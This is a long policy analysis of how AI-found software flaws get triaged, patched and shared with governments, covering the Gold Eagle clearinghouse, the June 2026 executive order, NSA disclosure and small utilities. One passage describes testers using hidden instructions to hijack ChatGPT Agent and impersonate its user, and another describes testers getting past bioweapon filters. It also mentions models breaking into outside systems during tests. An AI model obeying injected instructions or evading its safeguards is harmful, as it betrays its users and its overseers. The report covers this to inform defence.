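Suppose a volunteer maintainer has five hours a week for security and receives ten reports, half of them real. Checking each report takes two hours and fixing each real flaw takes another six, so the work takes 50 hours, or ten weeks. If the AI developer removes the false reports first, the work takes 40 hours, or eight weeks. If the developer also attaches a tested patch to each real report, and the maintainer can review the report and patch together in two hours, the work takes 10 hours, or two weeks. In this invented example, the patches save three times as much time as removing the false reports.

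Anthropic's disclosure policy addresses much of the complaint. The company agrees on a pace with maintainers, includes a candidate patch where it can, and says that a human researcher has generally confirmed each finding. It usually accepts the maintainer's view of a flaw's severity, unless it has credible evidence that attackers are already using the flaw. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days.

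This is hard to keep up. By November, according to its own numbers, the company had sent most of its reports without the outside firms' check. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked reports, which is reasonable if they have good tools of their own, but many reports turned out to be duplicates. Trail of Bits considers duplicates the easiest part of the problem, since even simple AI tools can compare a new report with the open ones. Governments could therefore reasonably expect developers to remove duplicates before reporting, and to send unchecked findings only to projects that want them.

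This will matter more from January 2027, because ten weeks of work won't fit into Anthropic's new 30-day deadline for serious flaws.

### Three ways to supply the labour

Claude Security is Anthropic's tool for companies that want to scan their own code and get proposed fixes. It grew out of a limited preview called Claude Code Security, in which Anthropic offered open-source maintainers faster access. In spring 2026, Anthropic released a public test version to all its large business customers, who used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the first three weeks. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to customers fixing their own code. It didn't break the total down by severity, so many of the vulnerabilities may have been minor. For infrastructure, the tool would help most at suppliers of control equipment, which own their code and have paying customers.

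Patch the Planet lends engineers to projects that have no such budget. It began in June 2026, and OpenAI says Trail of Bits committed its whole security research organisation to the initial effort. The first participants included the Python and Go programming languages and cURL, a data-transfer tool. Each engagement starts with a conversation about what the project needs. A selected project then gets an engineer for a week, patches, and six months of ChatGPT Pro. The maintainers decide which patches to use.

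In its first week the programme produced 64 proposed code changes across 19 projects, and maintainers had already merged 37 of them. By early November it covered 72 codebases and had reported 2,055 issues. About two-thirds of them (1,376) had no patch yet, so repair is well behind discovery even with engineers on loan. The programme's patch rate is still higher than that of Anthropic's open-source effort, where 12% of reported flaws had a known patch. The comparison is rough because Patch the Planet works with projects that applied for help, and its tally may include bugs that have little to do with security.

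A wider version would be cheap for these companies. At one engineer-week per project, 1,000 projects would take about 21 engineer-years and cost about $5 million, assuming an engineer costs $250,000 a year. A week is probably too short, given the unpatched two-thirds, but even a month per project would cost only around $20 million. OpenAI's pledge of $1 billion in credits is 50 times that. The companies may find it harder to recruit enough skilled engineers than to pay them.

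Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project with a budget of over $7 million a year, funds security audits of open-source projects and places experts with their maintainers. In March 2026, the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants, managed by Alpha-Omega and a sister organisation, from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI (Linux Foundation, 2026). In the announcement, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer, warned that "grant funding alone" won't solve the problem AI tools have caused, and argued that maintainers need active help sorting reports. Anthropic later partnered with Alpha-Omega to help maintainers handle bug reports.

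Kroah-Hartman is right that money alone doesn't get bug reports read. But a project can use cash to pay the person who already knows the code, which it can't do with credits or borrowed engineers. A visiting engineer leaves after a week, and someone else then has to maintain the patches. For a small library that thousands of controllers use, funding a part-time salary for two or three years may be the most useful help an AI developer could offer.

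### Getting the fix into products

In the invented case, Anthropic's count of patched flaws would go up on day 25, while the pumps stayed exposed until day 140.

A developer can do more to find out which products contain a repaired library, even though it can't see inside a utility's network. A software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program, makes this much easier. Trail of Bits added such lists to Python's Windows releases. If the pump program's supplier published one, the developer could tell the supplier on day 25 that its product needed the new library, help test the update, and later check that it had shipped. Developers could publish the date the update shipped next to the date of the original patch.

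### Rewriting old code in safer languages

Rewriting a program in a memory-safe language such as Rust, Go or Java can remove most of its memory errors, whereas patches remove flaws one at a time. C and C++ let a program write past the end of the memory it has set aside, which is the mistake in the sensor library. Memory-safe languages normally prevent this. About two-thirds of the roughly 95 flaws with public CVE records on Anthropic's November dashboard were memory errors. The share is probably lower in software generally, because many of the listed projects use C, and memory errors are easy to confirm when they crash a program.

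Many serious flaws would remain even if software were rewritten in a memory-safe language. One that Anthropic found in the wolfSSL cryptography library let an attacker forge certificates, so that a fake bank website would look genuine. Another gave strangers administrator powers over Rocket.Chat, a messaging program. Neither was a memory error. In DARPA's final, 12 of the 18 real flaws were in programs written in Java, which is already memory-safe. Even Rust doesn't rule out memory errors, because programmers can switch off its checks in places or connect it to C code. Anthropic's list includes a memory error in what appears to be a Rust file in Suricata, a program that monitors networks for attacks.

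A memory-safe program also tends to stop when it receives bad input. The utility would much rather have that than an intruder controlling its systems, but its pumps might still stop.

AI makes the translation cheaper, and differential testing can check it by running the old and new versions on the same inputs and comparing the results. Tests will still miss some differences, and some customers may depend on odd, undocumented behaviour. The volunteers may not know the new language. An old controller may have too little memory for the new program, or there may be no compiler that supports the new language on its processor. The supplier and the operator also still have to test the result as a major change.

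A program's size also affects how practical it is to rewrite. Zhang and colleagues list libexif, which reads data stored in photographs, at 16,000 lines of code, and Wireshark, which analyses network traffic, at 4.9 million. A developer could sensibly offer to rewrite small libraries that read messages from outside, and to pay for their upkeep. For most software in a running plant, patching and network barriers will probably remain the better use of money for years.

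### Gold Eagle

On 14 July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that the June executive order called for. *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) describes its three main jobs: collecting and ranking reports of flaws, reducing duplicate scanning, and telling defenders what to fix. Under the order, Gold Eagle is also meant to validate flaws and help distribute patches.

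Under the order, the clearinghouse consists of the secretaries of the Treasury, defence and homeland security, the national cyber director, and the heads of the NSA and CISA, according to the law firm Steptoe. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reported that the Treasury houses it. Unnamed open-source organisations and infrastructure companies also take part, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*.

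Suppose two developers both find the flaw in the sensor library. Each could report it through VINCE, CERT/CC's online system for coordinating disclosures. Software would identify the reports as duplicates and rank the flaw against other reported bugs, and CERT/CC's staff could then contact the volunteers. If US intelligence agencies knew that a foreign group was studying water controllers, Gold Eagle could move the flaw up the list and tell utilities how to protect themselves until the patch arrived.

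Gold Eagle couldn't make the volunteers write the patch or the supplier ship it. Taking part is voluntary, and the White House says the system uses the government's "existing authorities and resources", so it seems to have brought neither new powers nor new money. A lack of new money would be a problem for CERT/CC. Katie Moussouris, who runs the disclosure consultancy Luta Security, says in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) that CERT/CC lacks the analysts for a programme of this size. Without more analysts, reports could wait for weeks or months, and under the 2027 disclosure rules a finder might publish before an analyst had read the report. Paying for analysts would be one of the more useful things developers could do for the clearinghouse.

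Experts disagree about whether the government should do this at all. Alex Stamos, the security chief of a company that protects AI-written code, thinks the private sector is already doing a great job. That is fair enough for discovery, but the backlogs at Anthropic and Patch the Planet make it hard to accept for repair. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, thinks the worry about false reports is somewhat outdated and that the government has a more important role in telling people about a flaw and what to do about it. Moussouris expects little from attempts to coordinate scanning, because researchers around the world will keep scanning what they like. The government could at least stop its own agencies from duplicating each other's scans.

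Several industry clearinghouses have also appeared: Lightwell from IBM and Red Hat, Akrites from the Linux Foundation, and Athena from Chainguard. Anyone who finds a flaw now has to work out whom to tell and in what order. If the frontier developers agreed on one order and followed it, smaller finders would probably copy them.

### Who runs it, and who guards the data

The government has said little about how Gold Eagle is run day to day. The Treasury may lead it because large banks were among the first users of Mythos Preview. But maintainers and researchers have worked with CERT/CC and CISA for years, and Moussouris points out that the Treasury has no such relationships. Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* adds that the government and most private organisations still lack the basic processes for handling reports. Forwarding a flaw to a supplier does not help if nobody there is responsible for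 receiving it.

A central store of unpatched flaws is also an obvious target for spies and criminals. Anthropic publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding, which lets outsiders check later what it knew without seeing the details early. A clearinghouse couldn't rely on fingerprints alone, because two finders who describe the same bug in different words would produce different ones. It needs readable reports to spot duplicates, but it could delete working exploits once analysts had confirmed a flaw. Companies will want to know such rules before they share anything. Shane Barney, a former government security chief, sees industry participation as one of the biggest challenges and found little detail on protections, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*.

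Gold Eagle has shown few public results in the months since its launch. The White House said in July that it had begun to take in and rank reports. Inside Privacy noted that CISA and the NSA joined British, Dutch and Japanese agencies in publishing guidance on good disclosure practice the day after the launch, but that was a separate project. CISA published a fact sheet on 14 August, and Cybersecurity Dive reported a few days later that the programme's value was still unclear. There is no good public figure for how many reports it has handled or how many repairs followed. Moussouris had urged the government to record a baseline at the start, so that people could later tell whether the programme had helped. Developers could fill part of this gap by publishing how many findings they sent to Gold Eagle and what became of them.

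In October President Trump announced another body, the "Super Intelligence Force", to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure organisations, AI companies and civil society. Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA was absent from it. CISA's job is to work with all 16 infrastructure sectors, and it had said in August that it was helping to run the Gold Eagle clearinghouse. So the clearinghouse may learn of a dangerous flaw in a pump controller while a different group, without CISA, is talking to the water companies and the AI developers. The two groups can still share information, and the White House could add CISA at any time. Until it does, a developer would be wise to agree in writing on which office passes urgent warnings to operators, and to keep reporting flaws directly to the people who can fix them.

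## What could developers share with government before a model is released?

Before releasing a model, a developer can share with a government the model itself, the results of its own tests, and what it knows about how attackers misuse its existing models. A US executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days with their most capable hacking models before outside partners get them. Participation is formally voluntary, and the detailed terms are secret. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, but it also breaks into foreign computers, so it may prefer to keep some security flaws secret. In late 2026, AI companies told the NSA about weaknesses in encryption that helps protect the internet. The agency issued a public warning but didn't say which methods were weak.

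### Models, test results and misuse

Government staff with access to an unreleased model can run tests that the developer can't. An intelligence agency knows a lot about how foreign groups break into power companies, but much of that is secret, so it can't simply give the developer a realistic test. The government can also run the same test on several companies' models. For example, a government laboratory could connect the type of pump controller used by the hypothetical water utility to a test bench and see whether the new model can attack it. If it can, CISA could tell utilities to take that controller off the internet before the model is released. Without early access, CISA couldn't start testing until attackers could also use the model.

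A developer's own test results are quicker to share, and they can arrive earlier because companies test models during training. They also cover models that are never released. Defenders can use the results to decide what to fix first. If the next model writes browser exploits reliably but fails against industrial controllers, a power company should start with its office computers. But the developer chooses the tests, and a single score can be misleading, as GPT-6 Astra's much lower result on the rebuilt ExploitBench showed. A government should therefore ask for the model's settings, failed attempts and full records as well as the scores.

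Only the developer can see what attackers ask its models to do. When Anthropic noticed in mid-September 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude Code to break into networks, it investigated for ten days, closed accounts as it found them, and alerted affected organisations and the authorities. The public learned of the campaign two months later. The early warning let organisations that received it search their networks for intruders they would otherwise have had to detect on their own.

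Evidence of misuse also helps developers decide what to test before the next release. If attackers keep asking the current model to get from an office network to a control network, and it keeps failing, testers can try that task first on its successor. But a developer can't see what attackers do with an open-weight model on their own machines.

Warnings of this kind mostly travel through voluntary channels. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share AI-related threat warnings across infrastructure sectors. The June 2026 order doesn't mention this centre. The clearinghouse it created, Gold Eagle, handles software flaws, so it isn't an obvious place to report that somebody is using a model to study water controllers. A developer could send such a report to CISA and WaterISAC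 on the same day without waiting for a new body.

### The order of 2 June 2026

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave officials 60 days to produce a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework.

The benchmark is a secret set of tests of a model's hacking abilities. A model that passes a set threshold becomes a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science and technology adviser, the head of CISA and others. Officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate".

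A company can't determine whether its model is covered, because it can't see the tests. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, says developers of models with significant cyber capabilities should expect to have to ask whether they are covered. Some secrecy is sensible, since a company could train its model to do well or badly on a published test, and attackers could learn from it what the NSA considers possible. But a commentator quoted in the forum post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier* objects that most staff at AI companies have no security clearance and still have a right to know how the system works. The government could describe the threshold in general terms and keep only the test questions secret.

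Under the framework, a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model in development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and use;
- work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early.

The order doesn't define a trusted partner or specify whose choice prevails if the two sides disagree, but one stated purpose of choosing partners is to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. It also directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. A developer could cite both provisions to propose as trusted partners the suppliers that serve small operators, which Anthropic's 100-million-person test tends to leave out.

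### What the 30 days come before

Published descriptions of the order differ on this point. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, describes up to 30 days of access before release. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) places the 30 days before release "to wider audiences". A reader could easily take either description to mean the public launch. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, does not clarify this because it omits the 30 days.

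Under the order, the government gets access for up to 30 days before developers plan to release the models "to other trusted partners". The 30 days therefore come before the release to partners, not the public release. The word "other" suggests that the government itself counts as the first trusted partner.

Suppose a developer plans to give a model to its partners on 1 March 2027. The government could have it from 30 January. The order sets no minimum time between the partner and public releases, so the developer could release the model to the public in April, a year later or never. Software suppliers would do most of their repairs between those two releases. A developer could promise a government a minimum interval, which would help defenders more than a few extra days of official testing.

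The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer that handed over its model the day before release would still fit the order's wording. According to the same forum post, an earlier draft had allowed 90 days. If testers find something alarming on the last day, the order doesn't oblige the developer to delay the release or fix the problem.

Thirty days is long enough to run tests that already exist. GPT-6.2 Astra typically finished within a day even on AISI's Zero Energy range. But AISI needed months to build that range, so a government that wants to test models against water or power equipment has to build the test long before it receives the model.

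### No licence required

Nothing in Section 3 authorises a mandatory licence or approval for a new model. Just Security, a legal and policy journal, argues that the president couldn't have created one through the order anyway, because it relies on no statute that would allow this and the courts would quickly step in.

The clause limits only how officials may read that one section, so they can still use other laws. Later in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's newest models. The Brennan Center (2026) thought this might preview how the administration would regulate AI. The White House then asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model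 before its launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the framework is voluntary "in name only".

That may overstate the law, since a developer could still say no. But few companies would lightly refuse a government that has just shown it can cut off their customers.

The order doesn't protect the developer much either. It creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company couldn't sue under it if an official leaked details of its model. The company would need a separate agreement to be able to sue.

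### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework around the 1 August deadline but kept it private, CBS News reported in September. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In September, the nonprofit narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms AI companies received for joining Gold Eagle, the documents identifying the trusted partners, and the legal authority for these arrangements.

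On 30 October, the White House's cyber office refused to release any of its records on its framework for reviewing AI models before release, despite an agreement it had reached with a nonprofit in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The office did have to list what it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) counts 30 records totalling 60 pages. One is the seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The office withheld it under exemptions for classified information, for information that another law protects, and for privileged documents within the government. The last exemption seems odd for a text that companies would have to read before joining.

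Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework doesn't apply to open-weight models and quotes an AI lobbyist as saying that it "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models. This is a serious gap, because Kimi K3.1 Pro now roughly matches a restricted American model from June. The threshold, the list of partners and the rules for flaws that testers find are still secret. The list of partners probably matters most to a water utility, because the utility can't tell whether the supplier of its pump software is on it.

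The NSA may also be doing more than the order describes. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down. He also reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", but does not name them. If he is right, the system already works partly as an approval process, with no published standard.

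### Testing agreements in the US and the UK

CAISI, the NIST centre since renamed CAISSI, had security testing agreements with five developers by May 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI were first, in August 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI followed, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Amazon and Meta were not among the developers named.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can measure what an attacker could do after getting round the safeguards. A test of the public version can easily miss this. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow for tests on classified systems. The number of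 evaluations doesn't show how often a test changed anything.

CAISI is officially the industry's main contact for testing. But under the June order, the NSA's director decides which models are covered, and CAISI's parent body, NIST, is only one of the parties officials consult about the design. A developer may therefore have to satisfy both CAISI and the NSA.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models by agreement with developers. The British government signed legally non-binding memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. AISI publishes more of its results than the American bodies do. For example, a hospital's security staff can read how GPT-6.2 Astra got through Zero Energy but can't read the NSA's benchmark.

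Some tests have led to quick repairs. In 2025, OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and operates a computer for its user. CAISI's staff used the time to learn how it worked, and after the launch they found two previously unknown flaws. The flaws looked harmless at first because other protections kept them from being exploited. The testers then combined the flaws with hidden instructions that hijack an AI agent when it reads them. This attack, which worked about half the time, let the testers control the agent's computer session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

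Staff from the American and British institutes also attacked the filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons. One of their methods worked so generally that Anthropic redesigned that part of its safeguards instead of blocking only that method. Both cases made an AI product safer, but they did not make power plants or hospitals harder to attack, except perhaps any that used the product.

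### Would the NSA keep the flaws?

The NSA protects American networks and spies on foreign ones, often using the same knowledge. According to Gizmodo's *It Sure Seems Like Pete Hegseth Is Losing His War Against Anthropic*, the agency uses Anthropic's Mythos for offensive operations, probably against China and Iran. The article cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic has placed about six engineers at the NSA, though it is unclear whether they help with those operations. If a developer reports a flaw in a program that both American and Chinese utilities use, the NSA has a reason to want it left unpatched.

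Keeping a software flaw secret has caused harm before. The *Washington Post* reported in 2017 that the NSA had used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years and told Microsoft only after learning that somebody had stolen its attack tool. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. The thieves published the tool in April, and in May the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread around the world. WannaCry disrupted at least 81 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England, according to Britain's National Audit Office. The hospitals had two months to install the patch, but they would have had years if the NSA had reported the flaw when it found it.

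The US government has a procedure for these decisions, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under the version that the White House published in November 2017, it works like this:

1. An agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends either disclosing or keeping it.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day. Those with an interest in the flaw have five business days to agree or object.
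3. If they can't settle a disagreement among themselves, a review board decides, by majority vote if necessary. Its members come from the intelligence agencies and from departments such as Commerce, Energy, Treasury and Homeland Security. An agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council.
4. If the board chooses disclosure, an agency tells the supplier, within seven business days where possible. If it chooses to keep the flaw, it looks at the decision again every year.

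The members consider how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage an attacker could do with it, and how valuable it is for intelligence or operations. Departments that speak for banks and power companies have votes, which is better than leaving the choice to the NSA alone. But outsiders can't check the results. The government's first public figures, for 2023, showed that it disclosed 39 flaws, ten of which it had previously kept secret. It didn't publish the number it was still keeping secret.

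The process also lets a flaw bypass the normal vote if a non-disclosure agreement between an agency and a private company restricts what the government may do with the flaw. The June order promises developers non-disclosure terms to protect their models. Developers should make sure those terms don't also cover flaws in other people's software.

AI makes it less attractive for an agency to keep software flaws secret. In 2017, RAND Corporation researchers estimated that outsiders find about 5.7% of a stock of secret flaws within a year. A Harvard team put the yearly figure at 15 to 20%. At those rates, an agency that kept 100 flaws secret for a year would lose exclusive knowledge of about 6 to 20 of them. Both estimates predate AI that can find flaws by itself, and Anthropic now reports that different finders discover the same flaw more often. An agency that needs a flaw for only a few weeks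 might still risk keeping it secret.

A developer can also avoid most of the problem by telling the software's maintainer no later than it tells the government. If the volunteers who maintain the sensor library learn of the flaw on day 0, they release their patch on day 25, whatever the NSA would prefer. The agency could still use the flaw against foreign systems until their owners install the patch, but it couldn't keep the flaw secret for five years.

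Flaws that the NSA itself finds with an unreleased model are harder to deal with, because the developer may never hear of them. The order allows conditions on how the government uses a model during the 30 days, so a developer could ask that testers report any flaw they find in civilian software to the maintainer within, say, a week. CAISI could probably accept this easily. The NSA might refuse, but the developer would learn something from the refusal.

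### The encryption findings

The encryption disclosures of late 2026 tested these arrangements on a very large problem. Encryption scrambles data so that only the intended recipient can read it, and related methods let a computer check a digital signature. A water utility's engineers use encryption when they log in from home. A modern pump controller may check the supplier's signature before accepting an update, so an attacker who could forge signatures could send it a malicious update.

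Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, distinguishes two findings. One, which Anthropic published on 30 November, was a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some new "post-quantum" methods meant to withstand future quantum computers. Anthropic showed the results to the government and a group of outside cryptographers before publishing them, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. Independent cryptographers said the attack wasn't practical. The other finding, still unpublished, affects some of the encryption in use today. Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected methods.

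The private conversations had begun in the summer. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

The main public statements and reports then came within a single week:

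- **2 December.** The NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current encryption, and that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA urged those who run and supply the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. Eight large technology companies backed the call, according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*.
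- **3 December.** The *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. Any further work was to go to a small team in close contact with the agency, as Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relays.
- **5 December.** Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement.
- **8 December.** The NSA disputed the reports of a requested pause, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

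VandeHei also reports that the administration asked for a pause and that it is unclear whether all the companies complied. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the work. The NSA disputes the story, so exactly what it asked for is unsettled.

In the joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies confirm that their researchers separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the weaknesses "promptly" to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and won't publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They plan to move their systems to post-quantum encryption by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned. They don't announce a pause, and they argue that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from finding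 the same weaknesses.

Sharing test results clearly helped here. The models were unreleased, so government testers could not have started from a published one. Encryption has no single maintainer who could patch it, so thousands of suppliers have to change their products. A public warning from the NSA therefore probably does more than a private email to any one of them.

The warning is useful to a utility even without the details. A controller bought now may still be running in 2040, and the NSA warned that buying equipment without post-quantum protection could mean expensive hardware replacements later. The utility can ask its supplier about that protection before signing the next contract. But without the details, it can't tell which of its existing connections to replace first. The NSA's guidance lists several methods to remove, but it is written mainly for military and classified networks,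 and Matishak and Martin note that it doesn't describe those methods as broken or weakened.

Secrecy also had drawbacks. A utility that bought controllers in October had no warning, though the government could already have given one. After the announcements, rumours spread for lack of information, and some people feared that banks were days or weeks from losing their protection. The companies are keeping the discovery dates private, so outsiders cannot judge whether "promptly" meant days or months.

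The episode is mildly reassuring about whether an agency would keep flaws secret for its own use. An agency that wanted to keep reading other people's messages had a reason to stay silent, yet the NSA told people to change their encryption, and did so sooner than the companies had expected. But at least two companies had already found the weaknesses independently, so the NSA had little hope of keeping them secret. Its behaviour is therefore weak evidence of what it would do with a flaw that nobody else knew about.

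The reported pause could also affect what developers share next time. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that large companies and independent experts think controls on this research would harm national security. There is a reasonable case for a short, narrow pause if a foreign government might steal a working attack. But if developers expect every early report to bring a request to stop work, some will report later or test less. A government could reduce that risk by agreeing in advance on what would justify a pause, how long it could last, and who could end it.

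## What does it take for the help to work at a water utility or a hospital?

Help works at a small operator when someone who knows the plant has time to act on it. Most small American water systems have no security staff, and many small hospitals have no full-time security chief. A model can do much of the reading, listing and drafting, but employees still have to visit pump stations, change settings and run the plant by hand. Pilot projects that supplied people as well as tools have helped, though only at small numbers of utilities. Developers can pay for that labour for a while, but a permanent service probably needs public money. Operators have good reason to keep AI agents away from live control equipment, because models from four developers broke into real outside systems during tests in 2026.

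### Who works at a small operator

The United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems, and more than 81% of them serve fewer than 3,300 people. Tisdale (2026) told Congress in *Written Testimony of Nicole Tisdale* that the person who runs a rural treatment plant usually also drives the truck, reads the meters and answers the phone. Rural security jobs take about 70% longer to fill than other IT jobs. Security tools cost small communities three to five times as much per person as they cost large ones. Within ten years, 57% of rural operators plan to retire, and some plants will then lose the people who can run them without computers.

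These systems have the same duties under federal clean-water law as the largest utilities, but few specific security duties. The America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 required only systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their cyber risks and plan for emergencies, which leaves out about four-fifths of them. NAWC (2026), the trade body for private water companies, says the lack of uniform standards leaves many systems vulnerable and wants Congress to authorise an organisation to help develop them. More than 90% of its members already have security plans, so new standards might cost them less than they would cost a small town.

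Small hospitals are only slightly better staffed. Black Book Research, a market research firm, surveyed leaders at 187 hospitals with fewer than 150 beds, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cybersecurity takes back seat at rural hospitals facing Medicaid cuts*. In the firm's *Hospitals at Cybersecurity Crossroads*, 68% had no full-time security leader, 59% had no round-the-clock monitoring, and 52% had done no formal risk assessment in the past year. Help Net Security's *Why rural hospitals are losing the cybersecurity battle* reports a separate survey in which 73% of rural health organisations lacked staff and money and therefore struggled to comply with HIPAA, the federal privacy law that requires hospitals to protect patient records.

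This Week Health's *Cybersecurity Crisis Looms for Rural Hospitals Amid Funding Cuts* says hospital security budgets are often below 4% of IT spending, while TechTarget reports that several small providers spend 13 to 15%. At a hypothetical hospital with a $1 million IT budget, security spending would range from under $40,000 to $150,000, and even the higher amount might pay for only one specialist.

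A hospital that secures its own systems can also be harmed when a supplier fails. In February 2024, ransomware shut down Change Healthcare, which processed about 40% of US medical claims. A month later, 94% of hospitals in an industry survey reported financial harm and three-quarters reported harm to patient care, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2026). Giving those hospitals free model credits would not have kept the claims system running.

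### A town with free model credits

Suppose a water utility in a town of 3,000 people receives $10,000 in model credits. This utility is hypothetical, like the one in the earlier examples, but smaller. It has a superintendent, one plant operator, a part-time clerk and an outside IT contractor.

The work starts with a list of equipment. The model can produce a table of devices and software versions from invoices, old notes and photographs of labels. The operator has to drive to the pump stations to take the photographs. Otherwise, the list will reflect only the paperwork and may omit a modem that a contractor installed years ago. The superintendent has to approve sending the material to an AI company, because inventories and network diagrams are very useful to attackers. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, which the American and Australian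 cyber agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) wrote with partners in five other countries, warns of this risk.

The next step is to check the utility's connections to the internet. The model compares the list with a scan of the utility's own internet addresses and finds that the modem lets anyone reach a pump controller's login page. It can write out the steps for closing the connection. Before approving them, the superintendent has to ask the contractor, who uses the modem for emergency repairs and will need a safer way in. If nobody asks, the connection may stay open, or somebody may close it without warning and leave the contractor unable to reach a pump that fails overnight.

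To check configurations, the operator exports the controllers' settings and gives the model a copy. The model might flag a factory password, a former employee's account and a link between the billing and pump networks. The operator should approve each change, because an odd setting can have a good reason. For example, a pump may be set to start slowly so that it doesn't trip its breaker. If nobody acts on the findings, the weaknesses remain, and the written list of them could help an attacker who obtains it.

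The model can then match the equipment to published flaws, write to each supplier with exact version numbers, and track the replies. The supplier decides whether to produce a patch, and the superintendent decides when the plant can stop to install it, which may be months away. If nobody follows up, the supplier can easily ignore one small customer. A state association writing for 200 towns would probably get more answers.

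Last, the staff practise running the plant by hand. The model can turn manuals and the operator's notes into a one-page procedure for each pump and write a scenario for the drill. The superintendent approves the drill, and people have to turn the valves and read the gauges. Tisdale describes a real case in which staff in Minot, North Dakota, ran their treatment plant manually for several hours after a ransomware attack in spring 2026. A longer outage would be much harder for the invented town. Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of a week takes more than four people working 40 hours each, and the town has two who know the plant. An agreement with neighbouring towns to lend operators would help more than a better model.

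If these steps take 80 hours of staff time even with the model's help, and the staff can spare four hours a week, the job takes 20 weeks. Reading two million tokens of manuals and settings costs $50 at the $25 per million tokens that Anthropic listed for Mythos Preview, so the town would run out of staff time long before it ran out of credits.

### What pilots have achieved

The best figures on how many utilities accept free help come from a training programme. *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support*, by the nonprofit Cyber Readiness Institute, describes a two-year pilot, sponsored by Microsoft, that offered utilities a free course on passwords, updates, phishing and file storage, plus a personal coach. The institute hoped for up to 200 utilities, but 113 expressed interest, 72 started and 43 finished. Most participants needed well over the planned six weeks. When asked what might stop them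 from acting on the training, respondents most often named a lack of security staff (26 responses) and a lack of money (24).

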